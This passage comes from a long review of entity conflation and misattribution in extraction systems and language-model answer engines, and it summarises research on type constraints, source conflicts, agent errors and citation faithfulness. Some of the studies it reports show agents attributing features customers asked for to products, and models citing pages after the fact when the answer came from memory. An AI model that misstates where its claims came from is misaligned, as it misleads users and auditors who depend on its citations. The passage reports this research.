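The positional term is a bell curve around position $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is largest for groups in the middle. The brackets equal 1 for the candidate that the lexical or reflexive mechanism points to, and 0 for all others. The weights $w$ set how much each mechanism counts. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. The bell curve alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which item of a group the question asked for. Predictions based on the older view, in which the model looks up one exact position, scored only 0.44, less than the 0.5 for treating every candidate as equally likely.

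The researchers deliberately made the mechanisms point to different words, so these percentages are not error rates. In ordinary text all three normally point to the same word, and the model then answers correctly. But the result suggests that errors should appear first in long lists of similar items, with facts from one item attributed to its neighbour. Padding makes this worse. When the researchers put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

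The names in these experiments were all different, so the experiments didn't test the case that matters most for the Kellers, where two people share a name. The lexical mechanism finds a fact through the name in the question. If two people in the retrieved passages are called Keller, the name may lead to both, and the model would have to rely more on the imprecise positional signal. This is a guess, but researchers could test it with the same method.

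If it is right, extractors and language models conflate the Kellers for partly the same reason, since both look up facts by name and the two people share one. The rule that treats names as the same if their last words match makes this mistake. Such a rule doesn't explain why items in the middle of a list get mixed up, because it works equally well on the second name and the twelfth.

### Agents that describe the wrong product

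These errors also occur when no one induces them. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) examined agents that look up several products, flights or customer records, choose one and describe it. They looked for claims about the chosen item that were unsupported by anything the agent had read about it, and sorted these claims into three types. Suppose a customer asks for a waterproof jacket, and the agent compares two and recommends the second.

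- In cross-entity misattribution, the agent gives the second jacket the weight it read on the first jacket's page.
- In constraint projection, it calls the second jacket waterproof because the customer wanted a waterproof one.
- In fabrication, it gives a weight that contradicts the second jacket's page and comes from neither the other page nor the customer.

The experiments tested four open models (Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B), each on four sets of tasks. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the models.

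| Tasks | Runs with at least one error | Share of errors that are cross-entity misattributions |
|---|---|---|
| Retail service | 0.4–16.5% | 0–69% |
| Airline service | 4.5–34.0% | 0–26% |
| Telecom service | 0.6–54.1% | 0–100% |
| Shopping | 26.8–46.8% | 2–30% |

The shopping rates are too high to generalise from, because Zhu and colleagues chose runs with many of these errors. Qwen had the highest telecom rate, and all its errors there were cross-entity misattributions. But it completed only 4.1% of the telecom tasks correctly, so it struggled with the tasks in general. Among the runs Qwen did complete correctly, 17.1% still contained such an error, which a test that checks only whether the agent solved the task would miss.

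In shopping, between 63% and 96% of the errors were constraint projections, in which the model falsely attributes a feature the customer asked for to a product. The result looks like an extraction error, but it has a different cause, because a classic extractor reads the product page and never sees the customer's request. It is more similar to a chatbot accepting a false premise in a news question.

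Traces of the error are present before the agent writes it down. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen's activations just before it wrote each value in the shopping descriptions. Given one wrong claim and one right claim at random, the classifier ranked the wrong one as riskier 89% of the time. A version that also estimated which words the activations were leading towards reached 96%. The best checker from outside the model reached 83%. However, a program that used only which words occurred reached 78%, so some kinds of claim are more error-prone than others, and the activations may partly reflect that. The test covered only 274 claims.

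### A page against the model's memory

A language model can answer from its own knowledge or from the page it reads. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured which one models follow when the two disagree. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a source and then with a page that contained the answer. They also altered the answer on the page by varying amounts. For example, they might divide or multiply a dose by ten, or replace a name with a similar one or a silly one.

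The table covers only the cases in which exactly one side was right.

| Model | Page wrong, memory right: follows page | Page wrong, memory right: keeps memory | Page right, memory wrong: follows page | Page right, memory wrong: keeps memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% | 4% |
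| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% | 4% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer. Llama 3 did this in 26% of the cases where its memory had been right.

Whether it is an error to follow a wrong page depends on the task. The standard prompt included an instruction to answer from the retrieved text, and slot-filling assessors would have credited answers that followed a wrong page. Extractors with hand-written rules could not make the opposite error, overriding a correct page from memory, but the six models made it in 4–7% of cases.

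The models followed an altered page less often the further its value was from their own answer, and less often when they had been confident in that answer. Without a page, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 milligrams. The unaltered page gave 30. When the page was changed to say 45, GPT-4o answered 45, but when it was changed to say 300, GPT-4o went back to 20. Here the model's memory filtered out an error that a type constraint would miss, since 300 milligrams is still a dose.

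Adding related documents also made the models less likely to follow a false page. When Wu and colleagues added four, the share of cases in which GPT-4o followed the wrong page fell from 58% to 38%, and Claude Opus's share fell from 29% to 24%. But the extra documents lowered Claude's accuracy from 94% to 84% when the correct page was among them.

The answer key has at least one odd entry, which puts the men's Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating at 49.45 seconds, or about 730 kilometres an hour. One such entry won't change the totals much. Two bigger limits are that the models date from 2024 and that the researchers planted far more errors than a normal search would return. They warn against reading the percentages as rates for real use.

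### Pages against each other

An answer engine usually reads several pages, and they may disagree because one is wrong or because they concern different people. If two professors share a name, the engine should report on both, but if one page has a false date, the engine should leave that date out. Wang and colleagues built a test called RAMDocs that mixes the two situations. It takes 500 questions from *AmbigDocs* and gives each one to three correct answers, each backed by one to three documents. Up to two further documents contain a false answer, made by replacing the correct one with a plausible alternative, and up to two more are irrelevant or of poor quality.

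Models that read all the documents together answered between 20.6% (Qwen2.5 72B) and 32.6% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included everything correct and nothing false. A failed answer may therefore have repeated the false page's claim, left out a correct page's claim, or both, and the scores don't distinguish these cases.

Two smaller experiments changed one thing at a time, using 200 questions each and Llama 3.3 70B:

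- The researchers gave one correct answer a single document and the other between one and three. As the imbalance grew, the score fell by up to 8%, which the researchers attribute to the model dropping the answer with less backing.
- They gave two correct answers one document each and added up to three documents with the same false answer. The score fell by 46%.

Language models favor repeated answers, whether they are true or false. AskMSR was deliberately designed to do this by counting phrases in search results, while language models acquired a similar tendency in training. Both can therefore count one mistake copied across ten pages as ten independent pieces of evidence.

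Models scored higher when they read the documents separately. In one version, the researchers gave each document to its own copy of the model. The copies then compared their answers over several rounds, and a further step combined the answers. On the *AmbigDocs* questions, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 51.5% to 63.0% and Llama's from 54.2% to 58.2%. Some of the errors therefore arise when a model reads several passages at once, although the extra rounds probably account for part of the gain.

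Planted conflicts are simpler than those on the web. A false document in RAMDocs differs from a true one in a single name, and someone has verified which is which. Real pages can be out of date, half right or joking, and many copy from one another. But the planted versions may be harder in one respect, because a passage of at most 100 words with one altered name gives the model little reason to distrust it, whereas a real page has a web address, an author and perhaps a date. Swapping names in short passages can't show how well current answer engines use such clues.

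### Correct citations and faithful ones

If a model can answer from memory even when given a page, a link to that page may not show where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a page that the model retrieved and that causally influenced the statement. In the paper's example, a model is asked about the capital of Germany and has two documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises Berlin's nightlife.

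- The model takes the answer from the first document and cites it. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model answers from memory, finds that the first document agrees and cites it. The citation is correct but not faithful.
- The model answers from memory and cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin". The citation is neither.

Wallat and colleagues call the last two cases post-rationalisation. The first two produce the same text with the same link, so an auditor who compares answers with pages can't tell them apart. The researchers adapted a method from studies of written reasoning that tested whether a model's stated steps lead to its answer or merely accompany it. They found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. This figure is the top of their range for models available in 2024, not an average for answer engines.

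*ClashEval* shows why a test of this kind has to alter the page. When a model's memory agrees with the original page, the answer looks the same whichever the model used. If the answer changes when the page is altered, the page had an influence. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the original page and rejected the altered one as implausible. Wu and colleagues didn't ask for citations, so their figures can't confirm the 57%.

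Source errors also depend on how a system adds its links. Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents, as TREC teams did with answer projection. Others retrieve documents, write an answer from them, and run another search for the links. Wallat and colleagues class both as unfaithful by design, since the links play no part in producing the answer. A model that writes its citations along with the text may cite faithfully, but isn't guaranteed to. AskMSR and a language model can therefore misattribute sources for the same reason, that the answer was settled before the search for support began. This was clear from the order of AskMSR's steps, but detecting it in a language model takes an experiment.

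Faithfulness matters little for a simple fact such as a capital city, because readers can check a correct link however the model arrived at the claim. Wallat and colleagues are concerned with law and medicine, where the documents are hard to read and it is easy to misjudge whether they support a claim. Faithfulness also matters to people who want a false answer corrected. If the engine took the claim from the linked page, changing the page may change the answer. If the claim came from the model's memory, the engine may repeat it even after the page is rewritten, perhaps with a link to a different page.

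## Experiments with type constraints and other remedies in extraction

Extraction researchers often tested a remedy by running the system with and without it and comparing the results. Of these remedies, they studied type constraints most closely. A program can delete every triple whose relation contradicts the types of its names, but those types are guesses. If the tagger labels a woman called Vienna as a place, the program deletes a correct triple about her marriage.

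Roth and Yih (2004), in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, proposed a way to use contradictions between entity types and relations. Their method keeps the probability of every possible label and then chooses the types and relations together.

### Two names and one relation

A 2007 chapter by the same researchers, *Global Inference for Entity and Relation Identification via a Linear Programming Formulation*, gives an example from a news report in which an assembly elected Milan Ernjakovic, a Serb Democratic Party candidate, as a deputy speaker. One classifier predicts the type of each name, and another predicts the relation between each pair of names.

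| Decision | Most likely labels | Best separate choice |
|---|---|---|
| Type of "Milan Ernjakovic" | Place 36%, person 31%, organisation 23% | Place |
| Type of "Serb Democratic Party" | Person 41%, organisation 40%, other 15% | Person |
| Relation from Ernjakovic to the party | Works for 44%, none 26%, lives in 21% | Works for |

Picking the best option for each of the three choices separately gives a place that works for a person. But "works for" requires a person and an organisation, so at least one choice must be wrong. The method in effect multiplies the probabilities in each combination and picks the one with the highest product among those that satisfy every type constraint.

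| Ernjakovic | Party | Relation | Product | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Person | Works for | 0.065 | No |
| Person | Organisation | Works for | 0.055 | Yes |
| Place | Person | None | 0.038 | Yes |
| Person | Person | Kills | 0.003 | Yes |

The highest-scoring allowed combination is also the correct one. The relation classifier was fairly confident, while both type guesses only narrowly beat the alternatives, so taking the relation into account corrected the types of the two names. A program that only deleted bad triples would have lost the fact.

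Roth and Yih turn the multiplication into a sum by giving each label a cost of $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability. Unlikely labels therefore cost more. The best labelling $f$ has the lowest total cost:

$$C(f)=\sum_{u}-\log p_u(f_u)+\sum_{R_{ij}}\left[d^1(f_{R_{ij}},f_{E_i})+d^2(f_{R_{ij}},f_{E_j})\right]$$

The first sum covers every name and every pair of names. The second contains the type constraints. $R_{ij}$ is the relation from name $E_i$ to name $E_j$. The penalty $d^1$ is 0 if the relation accepts the type of its first name and infinite if it doesn't, and $d^2$ does the same for the second name. In the example, the three choices that contradict each other have a first sum of 2.73, lower than the 2.91 for the right combination, but the infinite penalty rules them out.

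Checking every combination is impossible even for one sentence. This one has eight names and therefore 56 ordered pairs. With four types and six relation labels (counting "none"), there are more than $10^{48}$ combinations. Roth and Yih used integer programming, a standard technique for finding the cheapest set of yes-or-no choices that obeys given rules. Each possible label gets a variable $x$, which is 1 if the program chooses that label and 0 otherwise. Written a little more compactly than in the paper, the rules for "works for" are:

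$$\sum_l x_{u,l}=1,\qquad x_{R_{ij},\text{works for}}\le x_{E_i,\text{person}},\qquad x_{R_{ij},\text{works for}}\le x_{E_j,\text{organisation}}$$

The first of the three rules gives each name and each pair exactly one label. The other two allow "works for" only between a person and an organisation. An 800-megahertz computer processed all 1,437 sentences in the experiments in less than 30 seconds.

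In the same example, the relation classifier also labelled Ernjakovic as working for Krajina, a region, and the joint choice removed this error. But the joint choice kept a false triple in which he works for the Serb Radical Party, which the same sentence mentions for another reason. This triple breaks no rule because the party is an organisation.

### Gains from choosing jointly

Roth and Yih tested the method on sentences from news articles, each containing at least one of five relations. They compared it with separate classifiers and with a pipeline, which guesses the types first and passes them to the relation classifier as an extra clue. These are the F1 scores:

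| Relation | Separate | Pipeline | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in | 48.2% | 51.4% | 56.2% |
| Works for | 46.4% | 47.5% | 52.0% |
| Based in | 50.6% | 49.9% | 51.7% |
| Lives in | 48.3% | 50.6% | 51.6% |
| Kills | 77.6% | 79.6% | 81.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement over separate classifiers came from precision. For "works for", precision rose from 51.6% to 72.9%, while recall fell slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%. The joint choice also eliminated incoherent predictions, in which a correct relation came with a wrong type for one of its names. Without it, between 5% and 25% of predictions were incoherent.

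The 2007 chapter repeats the experiment with less impressive results. The joint choice still beat separate classifiers on all five relations, but only two of the gains were significant at the 95% level. The pipeline now matched or beat the joint choice on every relation except "kills", where it did clearly worse. When Roth and Yih added the constraints to the pipeline, "works for" gained 2.3 points and "kills" 1.8, but the other three relations hardly changed.

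A relation classifier that is given the predicted entity types can apparently learn most of the type rules from examples, which leaves less for an explicit constraint to correct. The constraint may help more on unfamiliar text, where learned patterns are less reliable. One joint model did no better than a pipeline on text like its training data, but its precision was 13% higher on *New York Times* articles, which came from outside the training domain.

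The experiments also made the task easier than it is in practice. The system received the exact boundaries of every name, and the researchers left out sentences that contained no relation, which often cause false positives.

### Constraints on self-training systems

Constraints can also limit semantic drift in self-training extractors. Researchers used two kinds for this purpose: type checking and mutual exclusion.

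Mutual exclusion means that a term can belong to only one of several lists. A system that collects women's first names may pick up Ruby and Pearl, learn phrases that go with these words, and end up collecting gemstones. Curran and colleagues designed mutual exclusion bootstrapping in 2007 to prevent this. As Murphy and Curran explain in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, it extracts the competing classes at the same time, so that each limits the others. If the system is also collecting gemstones, it can put "emerald" on that list and keep it off the list of women's names. The drawback is that a word like Ruby, which is both a name and a gemstone, can't be on both lists.

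Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009), in *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, measured the effects of the two constraints separately. Their system learned 16 categories, such as athlete and city, and 14 relations, such as "plays for", from 514 million sentences. A person supplied 10 to 20 examples of each category and about as many of each relation. In every round, the system added up to 100 new examples and five new phrases to each category and relation.

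Type checking blocked a new pair of names unless the system had already classified both in the right categories. For "CEO of", the first had to be a person and the second a company. Mutual exclusion used the examples of one category as counterexamples for others. Once the system had accepted Boston as a city, appearing with "Boston" counted against any phrase proposed for finding scientists, and appearing with "mayor of" counted against any name proposed as a scientist. Mutual exclusion also applied to relations.

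The researchers ran the system with both constraints and then without each in turn. A judge who did not know which version an answer came from checked 30 answers per category or relation. The table gives the average precision.

| | Both constraints | Without mutual exclusion | Without type checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories after 5 rounds | 92% | 84% | 89% |
| Categories after 15 rounds | 83% | 63% | 79% |
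| Relations after 5 rounds | 92% | 88% | 57% |
| Relations after 15 rounds | 84% | 66% | 42% |

Type checking mattered most for relations, and its effect was already large after five rounds. Mutual exclusion mattered most for categories, and its effect grew with each round, as expected of a remedy for drift. The version without mutual exclusion still used the initial examples as counterexamples, so removing it completely would probably have made the results worse.

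The averages combine relations with very different results. Without type checking, none of the 30 sampled pairs for "plays for" were correct after 15 rounds, compared with all 30 when the system used both constraints. For "headquartered in", precision fell from 70% to 7%. For "CEO of", it fell only from 90% to 83%, perhaps because the phrases that express this relation rarely connect anything other than a person and a company.

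Even with both constraints, "headquartered in" was wrong in three cases out of ten. The paper doesn't list these errors, but one likely cause is confusion with "has offices in". Both relations connect a company with a city, so type checking can't tell them apart. The researchers couldn't declare them mutually exclusive either, because a company has offices in the city where it is headquartered.

Some categories drifted in every version. After 15 rounds, the full version listed 1,637 "countries", including "Bayfield Peninsula" and "Baltic Republics", but only 40% were countries. For hobbies, the system had learned the phrase "the types of", which can introduce almost any plural noun, and precision was 20%. Carlson and colleagues expected more categories to help by supplying more counterexamples. A category for regions, for instance, could have helped rule out "Bayfield Peninsula" as a country.

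The constraints also reduced the number of answers. The full version found an average of 191 pairs per relation, compared with 458 without type checking. Multiplying these by the average precision gives a rough estimate of 160 correct pairs with type checking and 190 without it. This suggests that type checking removed more than 230 wrong pairs per relation, along with about 30 correct ones.

### From names to real people

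Carlson and colleagues wanted a system that would run continuously, and their method became part of NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner at Carnegie Mellon University. According to a table in *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014), NELL had 306 kinds of relation and 435,000 facts rated at least 90% likely to be true.

The 2009 method stores names rather than the people or things they refer to. Two athletes called Anna Keller would share one entry, and a team that either of them played for would satisfy the constraint for both. The researchers left this problem for later work. NELL already had type checking and mutual exclusion, but it still needed a separate remedy for entity conflation, a program that afterwards sorted its names into separate senses. Of the senses the program created, 87% corresponded to real concepts, and 85% of the synonyms it proposed were correct.

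### A gain that did not survive

In *Relation Classification with Entity Type Restriction* (2021), Lyu and Chen applied type constraints to TACRED, a collection of sentences with 41 relations. Every marked name in TACRED has a type label, so they sorted the sentences by type pair, such as person and city, and trained a separate classifier for each of the more complicated pairs. The classifier for persons and cities chooses only among relations such as city of birth and city of residence. Another classifier first decides whether a sentence contains any relation.

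Lyu and Chen reported that the F1 of GCN, a neural network that uses the grammatical structure of a sentence, rose from 64.0% to 70.9%. The F1 of the language model SpanBERT rose from 70.8% to 75.2%, the best result on TACRED at the time, and its precision rose from 70.8% to 90.9%.

Olek (2023), in *About Evaluation of F1 Score for RECENT Relation Extraction System*, found that the program had used the correct answers of the test. The error arose in four steps:

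1. The first classifier sometimes let through a sentence that contained no relation.
2. The specialised classifiers couldn't correct this, because "no relation" was not among their possible answers.
3. The program did not run these classifiers during the final evaluation. It looked up their answers in files prepared earlier, from which it had removed every test sentence labelled "no relation".
4. If a sentence was missing from the file, the program answered "no relation", which was always right.

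Olek reran the SpanBERT version with the lookup error corrected:

| | Right relations | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, recreated | 2,182 | 246 | 89.9% | 65.6% | 75.9% |
| Corrected | 2,182 | 1,190 | 64.7% | 65.6% | 65.2% |

The error had hidden 944 false positives. For the GCN version, the corrected F1 is 61%. Both corrected scores are 3 to 6 points lower than those of the same models without any type restriction, so the apparent gain was a loss. Olek suggests that each specialised classifier had too few training examples.

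The re-evaluation leaves open whether type constraints can help on TACRED, because it tested a design in which the specialised classifiers had to name a relation even when there was none. A version that allowed "no relation" at that stage might have done better. But Lyu and Chen's own error analysis suggests that the effect is small. Only 144 (11%) of the 1,323 false positives from an ordinary GCN they trained broke a type constraint. GCN receives the types as part of its input and had evidently learned most of the rules.

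The 11% figure is doubtful. The model's reported precision and recall imply about 925 false positives, while 1,323 is the number of true relations it missed. If the 144 violations are among the 925, they make up about 16% of them, and deleting them would raise F1 from 64.1% to about 65.5%, which is more believable than a seven-point gain.

### Agreement between sources and extractors

Knowledge Vault was a Google project to build a very large database of facts from the web. Its four extractors worked on running text, page layout, tables and the labels that website owners add to their pages. Together they produced about 1.6 billion triples, most of them unreliable, so the system had to estimate which were true.

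For each triple, it recorded two numbers for each of the four extractors: the extractor's average confidence and the square root of the number of sources. The square root makes a hundred sources count only ten times as much as one. A separate classifier for each relation combined the eight numbers into a score. The classifiers could learn, for example, to give more weight to tables for one relation and to running text for another. A final step adjusted the scores so that about 90% of the triples rated at 0.9 were true.

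Knowledge Vault counted each website once, however many of its pages made the same claim, to avoid treating repetition as independent evidence. If two posts on the same blog gave Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, they counted as one source. The rule doesn't help when different websites copy from each other, and Dong and colleagues describe it as a very simple solution that they planned to replace.

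The system also estimated how plausible a triple was, using patterns learned from Freebase, a large public database. One such pattern was that siblings often attend the same school. The extractors gave a probability of only 0.14 to the claim that the ice hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their estimate was low because it relied on two indirect sentences. Adding the Freebase information that Richter was born and raised in Madison increased the probability to 0.61.

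| Evidence | Triples rated at least 90% likely |
|---|---|
| Page layout alone, the best single extractor | 94 million |
| All four extractors | 100 million |
| All four extractors and existing knowledge | 271 million |

Combining the extractors improved on the best single extractor by only about 7%. Most of the increase came from existing knowledge. About a third of the 271 million triples were not yet in Freebase.

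But Freebase also supplied the labels for training and testing. If it listed a different value for the same person and relation, the system treated the new value as false. This favours a method that learns from Freebase. Dong and colleagues therefore had people check triples from ten relations. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random true triple above a random false one. Adding existing knowledge to the extractors raised this figure from 87.2% to 95.9% with Freebase's labels, but only from 85.2% to 86.9% with the human raters' labels.

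Existing knowledge acts like a type constraint with exceptions, making some triples less likely without forbidding them. It has a similar drawback, since the system needs more evidence to accept a true but unusual fact, such as that a player who grew up in Madison studied in Boston.

### Limits on the number of values

Another remedy limits how many answers a relation can have. A person has one birthplace, so if a system finds two, at least one should be wrong. Dong and colleagues tried to enforce this by making the probabilities of all the proposed birthplaces add up to 1. Early experiments did not work very well, because sources often give the same fact at different levels of detail. For example, Obama was born in Honolulu and also in Hawaii. If each answer starts with a probability of 0.9 and the two must add up to 1, each drops to 0.5, even though both are correct.

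Facts that change over time cause a similar problem. Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and Larry Page succeeded him. A limit of one chief executive per company would make these two correct triples conflict unless the database also stored dates.

Softer limits looked more promising. Most people have between none and five children, so an entry that lists 100 children for one person probably combines several people. A parent is usually about 15 to 50 years older than a child. Rules of this kind could catch some entity conflations that type constraints miss, such as a merged entry that gives a woman a son older than herself. Dong and colleagues reported some promise in early tests with numerical values but had not yet built the method fully into Knowledge Vault.

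A limit can also set a minimum. In one experiment, Roth and Yih told their program which sentences described a killing and required it to find at least one killer and victim in each:

$$\sum_{R}x_{R,\text{kills}}\ge 1$$

This rule raised the F1 for "kills" from 81.7% to 86.2%. It suits a question whose answer is known to be in the text. It would force the program to report a killing that isn't there if it were applied to a sentence without one.

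### A second system to check the first

From 2013, the slot-filling evaluations included a separate track for programs that checked other systems' answers. NIST's *Slot Filler Validation/Ensembling at TAC 2016* (2016) traces the idea to a task from 2010 and 2011. The organisers turned each proposed answer into a sentence, such as "Marta Keller is married to Paul Ott", and the checking program had to decide whether the cited document implied that sentence. Auditors of AI Overviews now check in much the same way whether linked pages support the claims.

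In 2013 the task became filtering. The checker received answers from many systems and marked each as right or wrong. It could analyse the text more thoroughly than the original systems had, or compare the systems with one another. The organisers then removed the rejected answers and measured how much each system's F1 changed. From 2015, a checker could also select answers from several systems to make one new set.

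A filter cannot add an answer that the original system missed. The best system of 2013 had a recall of 33%, so removing all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones would have raised its F1 only from 37% to about 50%. Selecting answers from several systems avoids this limit, because the systems miss different answers. A combination of systems that took part in both 2013 and 2014, trained on the earlier results, reached an F1 of 48.6% on the 2014 task, compared with 39.5% for the best single system that year.

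As with websites, agreement between systems is weaker evidence if the systems share the same faults. NIST therefore labelled each answer with the team that produced it, so that a checker could avoid counting several versions of one system as independent votes.

The 2016 evaluation also showed why early checking is useful. Some questions had two steps, such as finding the schools that a person's children attended. If a system named the wrong child in the first step, the scorers marked every school it gave for that child as wrong. A checker that removed the wrong child also removed those schools.

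### Costs of type constraints

Someone has to write the type constraints, and it is hard to do so without excluding true facts. *Learning with Silver Standard Data for Zero-shot Relation Extraction* (2022) lists constraints for relations taken from Wikidata, a public database. The entry for the mouth of a watercourse has 16 combinations of rivers, lakes, streams and tributaries, but none includes a sea, so a system that applied the list strictly would reject the fact that the Nile flows into the Mediterranean. The performer of a work must be a person, which excludes bands and orchestras if the tagger labels them as organisations.

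Other entries seem to reflect how a particular tagger labels text. The relation "successful candidate", which connects an election with its winner, requires a date and a person, presumably because the tagger labels phrases like "the 2008 election" as dates. With a better tagger, this constraint would start to reject correct triples.

Errors in entity types can also cause errors in relations. Lyu and Chen used the types supplied with TACRED, but a system working on new text has to predict them. If it tags a city as a person, a type-restricted classifier cannot choose "city of birth", however clearly the sentence states it. In a self-training system, the error can last longer. Once "Baltic Republics" is on the list of countries, the type check will accept it as a country where a company operates. Roth and Yih's method, which chooses types and relations together, can correct a wrong type if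 the relation is clear enough, but they note that in rare cases it also replaces a right label with a wrong one.

Some of these drawbacks would be smaller if constraints penalized violations instead of forbidding them. Roth and Yih's formula allows this, because strong evidence from the text can outweigh $d^1$ and $d^2$ if they are finite. A sentence that plainly describes the Nile's mouth could then override an incomplete list. But the developer has to choose the size of each penalty, and a smaller one also lets more real errors through.

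Penalizing or banning answers of the wrong type does not prevent wrong answers of the right type, such as naming Reuter as a founder of China News Agency. Most entity conflation errors are of this kind. A finer type scheme can distinguish an athlete from an architect with the same name, but not two athletes with the same name.

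## Tests of the old remedies on language-model systems

Engineers can apply a type constraint to a language model by putting the rules in the prompt, blocking forbidden output while the model writes, or checking the finished answer. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with models that fill or query databases. An answer engine's prose is harder to constrain because a program must first work out which relation a sentence expresses and what it connects.

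### Type rules in the prompt

Apple has run a large system of this kind since May 2025. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam et al., 2025) describes how it keeps a database of facts up to date, mainly from Wikipedia. When an article changes, a program writes a prompt about the article's subject. The prompt lists only relations that suit that type of subject. These come from an ontology, a machine-readable list of types and the relations each can have. In the paper's example, the model finds "5 ft 11 in" in the article on Taylor Swift and assigns it to the relation "height".

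The system has extracted 19 million facts for 195 relations, with 98.8% precision. Apple's staff check about 2,000 random triples a week, and the system stays in use only if precision is at least 95%. Khorshidi and colleagues don't report the precision without the ontology, so the contribution of the type rules is unknown.

Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Wikontic*, did run their system with and without such rules. It turns text into triples in three steps, using type constraints from Wikidata:

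1. A language model extracts triples, gives each name a type and adds qualifiers such as dates. A sentence about the film *Inception* yields (Nolan, directed, Inception), the types "human" and "film", and the year 2010.
2. The model picks a Wikidata type for each name from the ten closest matches. A program lists the relations that Wikidata allows between the two types, in either direction, and the model chooses the one that fits the text.
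3. The model compares each name with similar names of a compatible type in the database and merges those it considers the same, such as "Nolan" and "Christopher Nolan".

The second step tries to replace a bad relation instead of deleting the triple, much as Roth and Yih's method did. The researchers tested this by having a model answer questions that require combining several facts, using only the triples. GPT-4.1 mini reached an F1 of 55.9% with all three steps and 48.8% without the second. Some of this gain may have little to do with types, because the second step also gives relations uniform names, so that "directed" and "director" become one relation. Removing the qualifiers lowered F1 to 39.4%, a larger drop than removing the type rules caused.

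The type rules reduced coverage only slightly. In a test with 80 questions, the database contained the right answer to 77 with the rules and 78 without them. Deleting the few triples that still broke a rule lowered the 77 to 75. Chepurova and colleagues did not measure the precision of the triples.

*DISCIE* (2025) describes an extractor that receives the types of both names. Its precision fell by many points without them. But the extractor could often predict the relation from the types alone, without the text, so it may partly have guessed the usual relation for such a pair, such as employment for a person and a company.

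Comparisons of this kind can also favour the ontology unfairly. *Ontology-grounded Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction by LLM under Wikidata schema* (2024) points out that a model without a fixed list loses points for finding relations that the answer key doesn't cover.

*When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) found that logical rules other than type constraints hardly affected accuracy. It tested two such rules on 998 documents. One added the reverse of a relation, so that if Anna is Marta's parent, Marta is Anna's child. The other deleted extra values where a relation can have only one. Switching off the first rule reduced added triples from 451 to 10, and switching off the second restored 41 deleted triples. F1 changed by no more than 0.13 percentage points in either case. The answer key was incomplete, so some of the added triples may have been true but counted as wrong.

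### Restricting what the model can write

Models don't always follow rules in a prompt. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) tested two models with the same lists of permitted relations. One model always kept to the lists, but the other sometimes invented natural-sounding relations that were not on them, despite explicit instructions.

Constrained decoding makes it impossible for a language model to depart from the permitted outputs. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step the program blocks every candidate token that cannot lead to a permitted output. The model then chooses from the rest.

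In *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting*, Šakota and West (2025) tested the effect of restricting a system's output to a fixed list of 2.6 million entities and 888 relations. They ran an existing extractor, SynthIE, and their own system, BoostIE, on 10,000 short texts, with and without the restriction. In some tests they removed entities mentioned in the text from the list, since a little-known person would be missing from it.

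| System and texts | Precision, free | Precision, restricted | Recall, free | Recall, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthIE, all texts | 33.4% | 31.7% | 34.8% | 39.8% |
| SynthIE, entities missing from the list | 15.2% | 13.6% | 34.5% | 40.4% |
| BoostIE, all texts | 54.7% | 57.2% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| BoostIE, entities missing from the list | 31.6% | 38.7% | 43.8% | 46.0% |

The restriction raised SynthIE's recall but slightly lowered its precision. It corrected wording, for example by changing the relation "produces" to the official "product or material produced". But it also caused a new kind of error when a text mentioned Carol Dollard, who works for PepsiCo and was not on the list. The unrestricted model named her correctly. The restricted model could not write her name and, instead of omitting the fact, stated that Carol Douglas, who was on the list, worked for PepsiCo.

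Here the remedy causes entity conflation. An answer engine that could name only people in its database might well make the same error, replacing private individuals with better-known people who have similar names.

BoostIE reduces this problem with a second model, which reads the text together with the free and the restricted output. It learns from examples that a name appearing in only one of the two outputs is suspicious. This means the system has to write its output three times.

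Restricting only the format of the output is safer but achieves less, since a model can still fill a required "date" field with the wrong date. *Lot Machine* (2026) tested models that extract details of the items for sale from auction catalogues. Forcing them to use a fixed set of fields improved most models' accuracy slightly, though one model's score fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Small models running on local computers failed to produce valid files without the restriction.

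### Checking finished answers against type rules

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) reports the most direct test of type rules as a check on language models. Seven models answered 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins, three times each. They wrote database queries rather than searching web pages. Queries are much better suited to type checks than prose because every relation in them is explicit.

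The researchers explain the check with three invented questions about Dublin. Suppose that an ontology allows only persons to have a birth date.

- A model is asked when Dublin was founded and looks up the city's birth date. The check catches this error.
- A model looks up Dublin's population correctly, but the ontology's authors forgot to include "population". The check raises a false alarm.
- A model is asked who founded Dublin and looks up people who were born there. The check misses this error, because the people are persons and Dublin is a place.

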